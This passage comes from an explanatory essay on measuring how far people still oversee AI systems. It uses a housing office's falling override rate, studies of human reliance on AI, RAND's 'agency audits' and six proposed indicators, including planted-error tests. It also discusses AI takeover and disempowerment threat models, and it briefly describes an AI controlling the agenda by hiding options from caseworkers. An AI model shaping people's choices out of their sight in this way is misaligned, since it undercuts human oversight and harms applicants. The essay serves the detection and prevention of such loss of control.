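| Override rate | 20% | 5% |

The model's accuracy rose from 92 to 95 per cent. Its errors reached 40 applicants in both years, so a manager who relied on complaints would notice no change. But staff caught half of the model's errors in year one and only a fifth in year two. If an update in year three made the model err in 200 cases, staff would let 160 errors through at the year-two rate, compared with 100 at the year-one rate.

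Applicants were nevertheless better off in year two, when there were 80 wrong decisions. There were 200 in year one, including 160 in which caseworkers overrode a good score. The fall in the override rate from 20 to 5 per cent therefore reflects both an improvement and a loss of protection, and nobody could separate the two from the rate alone.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, can show why the staff caught less. It separates a person's ability to tell good scores from bad ones from her general willingness to override. The usual measure of ability is

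*d′* = *z*(share of bad scores overridden) − *z*(share of good scores overridden),

where *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations. In year one the caseworkers overrode 50 per cent of bad scores and 17 per cent of good ones, which gives a *d′* of 0.94. In year two they overrode 20 per cent and 4 per cent, which gives 0.89. They could still tell good scores from bad almost as well as before, but had become much more reluctant to act on what they saw. The form they had to fill in for each override would be an obvious suspect, and training them to spot errors would miss the point.

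### Measuring whether people rely on AI at the right times

Researchers use the term "appropriate reliance" for following an AI when it is right and not when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure it. Some common measures, such as how often people agree with the AI or change their minds after seeing its answer, don't capture appropriate reliance because they don't take into account whether the answer was right. Questionnaires about trust can't establish it either, since someone can trust a system simply because it tends to agree with her.

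Many of the experiments count over-reliance, which means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance, which means rejecting right advice. These measures are better, but they can count a person's own mistakes as over-reliance. If a caseworker would have put a family too low without the model's advice, and the model puts the family too low as well, she counts as over-relying on it. Researchers can avoid this by recording her judgment before she sees the model's, and then looking only at cases where the two differ. From these cases they can measure relative AI reliance, which is how often a person who started out wrong switches to the AI's right answer, and relative self-reliance, which is how often a person who started out right keeps her answer when the AI is wrong.

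Both should be as close to 100 per cent as possible, but in practice they often fall far short. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions on matters such as skin cancer, faked videos and the chance that an offender would be arrested again. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer in only 34 per cent of the cases where it was right, and rejected it in 80 per cent of the cases where it was wrong. Unlike the housing office's staff, these people mostly erred by sticking to their own opinion too much. Experiments in which participants follow an AI's mistakes are therefore a poor guide to what any particular office will find.

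A low average can also hide the cases that matter most. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams that answered questions with AI help, when people started with the right answer, wrong advice misled them only 1.7 per cent of the time. When two AIs gave the same wrong answer, the figure rose above 10 per cent. An office that bought a second model to check the first could therefore make its staff less likely to object when both were wrong.

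Berger and colleagues also tested an arrangement that would produce these measurements as a by-product. A person and an AI judge each case without seeing the other's answer, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. This beat the usual arrangement, in which a person decides after seeing the AI's advice, by about 4.5 percentage points on average. It needed a second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset. An office with seven caseworkers might not manage that for every file, but it could use the arrangement on a sample, which would ensure it always had some human rankings to compare with the model's.

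The arrangement was more accurate overall because it accepted more of the AI's right answers, but it wasn't better at stopping the AI's errors. When the first person had correctly disagreed with the AI, the tie-breaker rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47 per cent of the time, because people working alone often make the same mistakes as the AI. An office that judged its procedures only by overall accuracy would choose this one without noticing that it let more of the AI's errors through.

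Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used people without relevant expertise, and few researchers have followed how reliance develops over time. So there is little evidence of what a professional's reliance normally looks like after four years with the same system.

### Who can settle a decision

Measures of reliance describe one person and one piece of advice, but Moon and Boudreaux, of the American research organisation RAND, want to measure influence over whole institutions. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. In this theory, a coalition is decisive if its members can settle a choice whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would stop it from being decisive.

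A committee of five that decides by majority has ten minimal decisive coalitions, one for each possible group of three members. If AI systems replace two of the members, there are still ten, but only one consists entirely of humans. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small the minimal ones are and who belongs to them. At the extreme, a single minimal coalition settles every choice. That would also be true under a human dictator, so the membership of coalitions matters as well as their number and size.

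In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux says his team is developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making. He suggests watching how often people override an AI's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and whether the AI handles one task or many. The team also wants governments to consider a minimum number of human participants for high-stakes decisions, and wants organisations to check whether they could restore human decision-making if they had to.

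An institution's rules may describe coalitions that no longer exist in practice. On paper, any caseworker can still decide where an applicant goes. Boudreaux considers the subtlest danger to be agenda control, where an AI shapes which options people see. Caseworkers can't override the omission of an option they have never heard of, so the override rate would still look normal. An office could test for this by regularly showing its staff a random sample of the options the system had left out or put at the bottom.

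*AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) proposes measuring what share of actions AI tools start, and how often people override them, in tasks such as issuing login credentials or repairing software. It predicts that people who approve decisions will increasingly do so without re-examining the reasons if their organisations adopt AI without firm limits. In finance, it suggests checking whether a trade or loan has become practically irreversible before anyone reviews it.

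Some researchers would prefer a general mathematical measure of power. *Empowerment*, a measure from 2005, is roughly the amount of information that a person's actions can carry into the future. A caseworker whose override button works can bring about two outcomes, which gives her one bit of empowerment. If the software ignores the button, she has zero bits. But someone who could paint the office any of a thousand colours would have about ten bits, even with no say in who gets a flat. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) rejects empowerment as a basis for calculating lost control because it has no connection to what the person wants. The paper also rejects POWER, which averages how well someone could do across many possible goals. If an AI gave a person many good things whatever she did, she would have a high POWER score but no control.

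Any single score would also hide who has the influence, so a country where ten people controlled every AI system might still score fairly well. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses a scale from 0 to 1 for effective human agency, but only as shorthand, and warns that the scale doesn't show how influence is distributed or which decisions people can still contest.

Governments already collect some relevant economic figures. According to Kulveit and colleagues, labour's share of American GDP has been so stable for over a century that a large and lasting fall would stand out, even if people were getting richer. The comparison with oil states, which *Position* (2026) also makes in arguing for taxes on AI, is a reason to watch where governments get their revenue. Finance ministries could publish the shares of revenue that come from workers and from AI companies. Both figures could move for other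 reasons, such as an ageing population or one very profitable year for technology companies. They also would not show what was happening in any particular office, and might change only after thousands of offices had changed.

### Six indicators for one office

A city could monitor its own institutions more closely using the indicators below. They are based on the conditions under which people could lose influence without resisting, for example when humans are in control only in name, opting out is difficult, or people are losing skills. Nobody appears to collect the indicators marked "New suggestion".

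| Indicator | Status | Who holds the data | Likely false alarm | Early or late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of errors passed | Measured in experiments | The office, with an outside panel to judge what was right | Test cases that are harder than real ones | Early |
| Override and appeal rates | Measured in some places | Software logs, the office and tribunals | A better model lowers both | Overrides early, appeals late |
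| Performance with the system off | Measured in a few studies; Moon and Boudreaux propose a similar test | The office, through drills | Staff lose skills that nobody needs | Early, if drills start before skills fade |
| Cost of leaving | New suggestion | The finance department and the vendor | Any useful service becomes costly to give up | Early |
| Decisions with no recorded authorisation | New suggestion | Council minutes, contracts and update logs | Trivial software changes | Earliest |
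| Repeated polls on AI's right to decide | New suggestion; existing polls ask related questions | Polling companies | News, wording and party politics | Late |

**Errors passed.** In year two the model erred in 5 per cent of cases, so a panel would have to reassess about 800 files to find 40 real errors. The office could instead plant bad scores on invented applications and see whether staff notice, as *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests. Airports similarly insert fake images of weapons into baggage scans. If the share of errors staff catch fell from half to a fifth, about 40 planted cases a year would give the office an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall, at the 5 per cent significance level. The software would have to remove the invented applications before anyone allocated flats.

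People are worse at spotting things that rarely appear, so planting too many bad scores would make the staff look more alert than they usually are. According to a reply to the post, such tests also focus on failures that somebody expected and miss the incentives that stop people from acting on what they notice. A caseworker may see that a score is wrong but leave it alone for fear of blame. The office could ask staff in confidence which scores had looked wrong, and compare those with the scores they overrode.

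**Overrides and appeals.** The override figures from Polish job centres show that such data can exist, but they mean little without knowing how many of the computer's profiles were wrong. The number of appeals is easier to interpret alongside the share that succeed. A fall in appeals may mean that decisions have improved if a smaller share succeed, or that people with good cases are giving up if a larger share do. In Australia, a public tally of how often tribunal members rejected income averaging might have exposed the fault in Robodebt well before a court case did, although appeals always come after the harm.

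One sign is how well caseworkers perform with the system off. Every few months, each caseworker could rank a small set of files with the score hidden, and the panel could grade the results. The colonoscopy study in Poland measured something similar, but a planned drill would give clearer evidence.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to start monitoring early. It models a society in which good decisions need both general knowledge that everyone shares and knowledge of the particular case. When people make an effort to learn, they also add to the shared knowledge. According to a summary by the MIT Stone Center, moderately accurate AI can help people, but very accurate AI discourages that effort so much that it can leave them worse off overall. The model also has a tipping point, because shared knowledge needs continuing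 effort to sustain it. These results come from equations and are not based on measurements of any real profession. If they are roughly right, an office should worry more about its staff's skills as its AI improves.

A drop in unaided performance isn't always a problem. Caseworkers who can no longer add up nights in shelters by hand have lost little of importance, like sailors who rely on satellite navigation. The drill should therefore test the judgments the office would need if the model failed, such as recognising when a family is in danger.

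**Cost of leaving.** Each year the finance department could estimate how much money and time the office would need to carry on without the model. In year one it would have needed almost nothing, but by year four it would have had to pay five new salaries, train staff and clear a backlog. A high cost doesn't prove that anything is wrong, since giving up piped water would also be very expensive for a city. The warning sign is a cost that keeps rising when nobody with the authority to accept it has seen the figure.

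**Missing authorisation.** An auditor could list the changes that affected who gets a flat and check for a record that someone authorised each one knowing what it would do. The housing office could not produce such a record for any of its four changes, from the software contract to the unfilled posts.

This indicator could have given a warning the morning after the update that sorted the queue, before anyone's skills or opinions had changed. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* makes the related prediction that outcomes will become harder to trace to identifiable people. To avoid many false alarms, the auditor would have to count only changes that affect what somebody receives, and not changes such as a new font. Even that would be a lot of work if the vendor retrained its model every week.

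**The right to decide.** A pollster could ask every year, in the same words, whether an office may hold an applicant to a ranking she has good reason to dispute, and tell only half of the respondents that a model made the ranking. The answers would show whether people were coming to see a model's decisions as legitimate, though probably only after the model had been in charge for some time. Growing acceptance wouldn't be alarming in itself, because the council might have held a proper vote on using the model in the meantime.

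Chatbot companies could add evidence about private life. Anthropic's researchers published their grading instructions so that others could apply them to different chatbots. If several companies reported each year how many users tell a chatbot that it knows better than they do, readers would be less likely to mistake a shift in one company's customers for a change in society. But only the companies hold the records of those conversations, and a bad result would embarrass them.

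The housing office has a similar conflict of interest, and its managers could also learn to game the measures. If they set a target for overrides, caseworkers could meet it by moving a few people up the queue at random. They couldn't pass the planted-error test that way, because overriding 5 per cent of scores at random would catch only about 5 per cent of the planted errors. The test works only if nobody in the office knows which files are invented, so the city's auditor would have to write them and keep the list.
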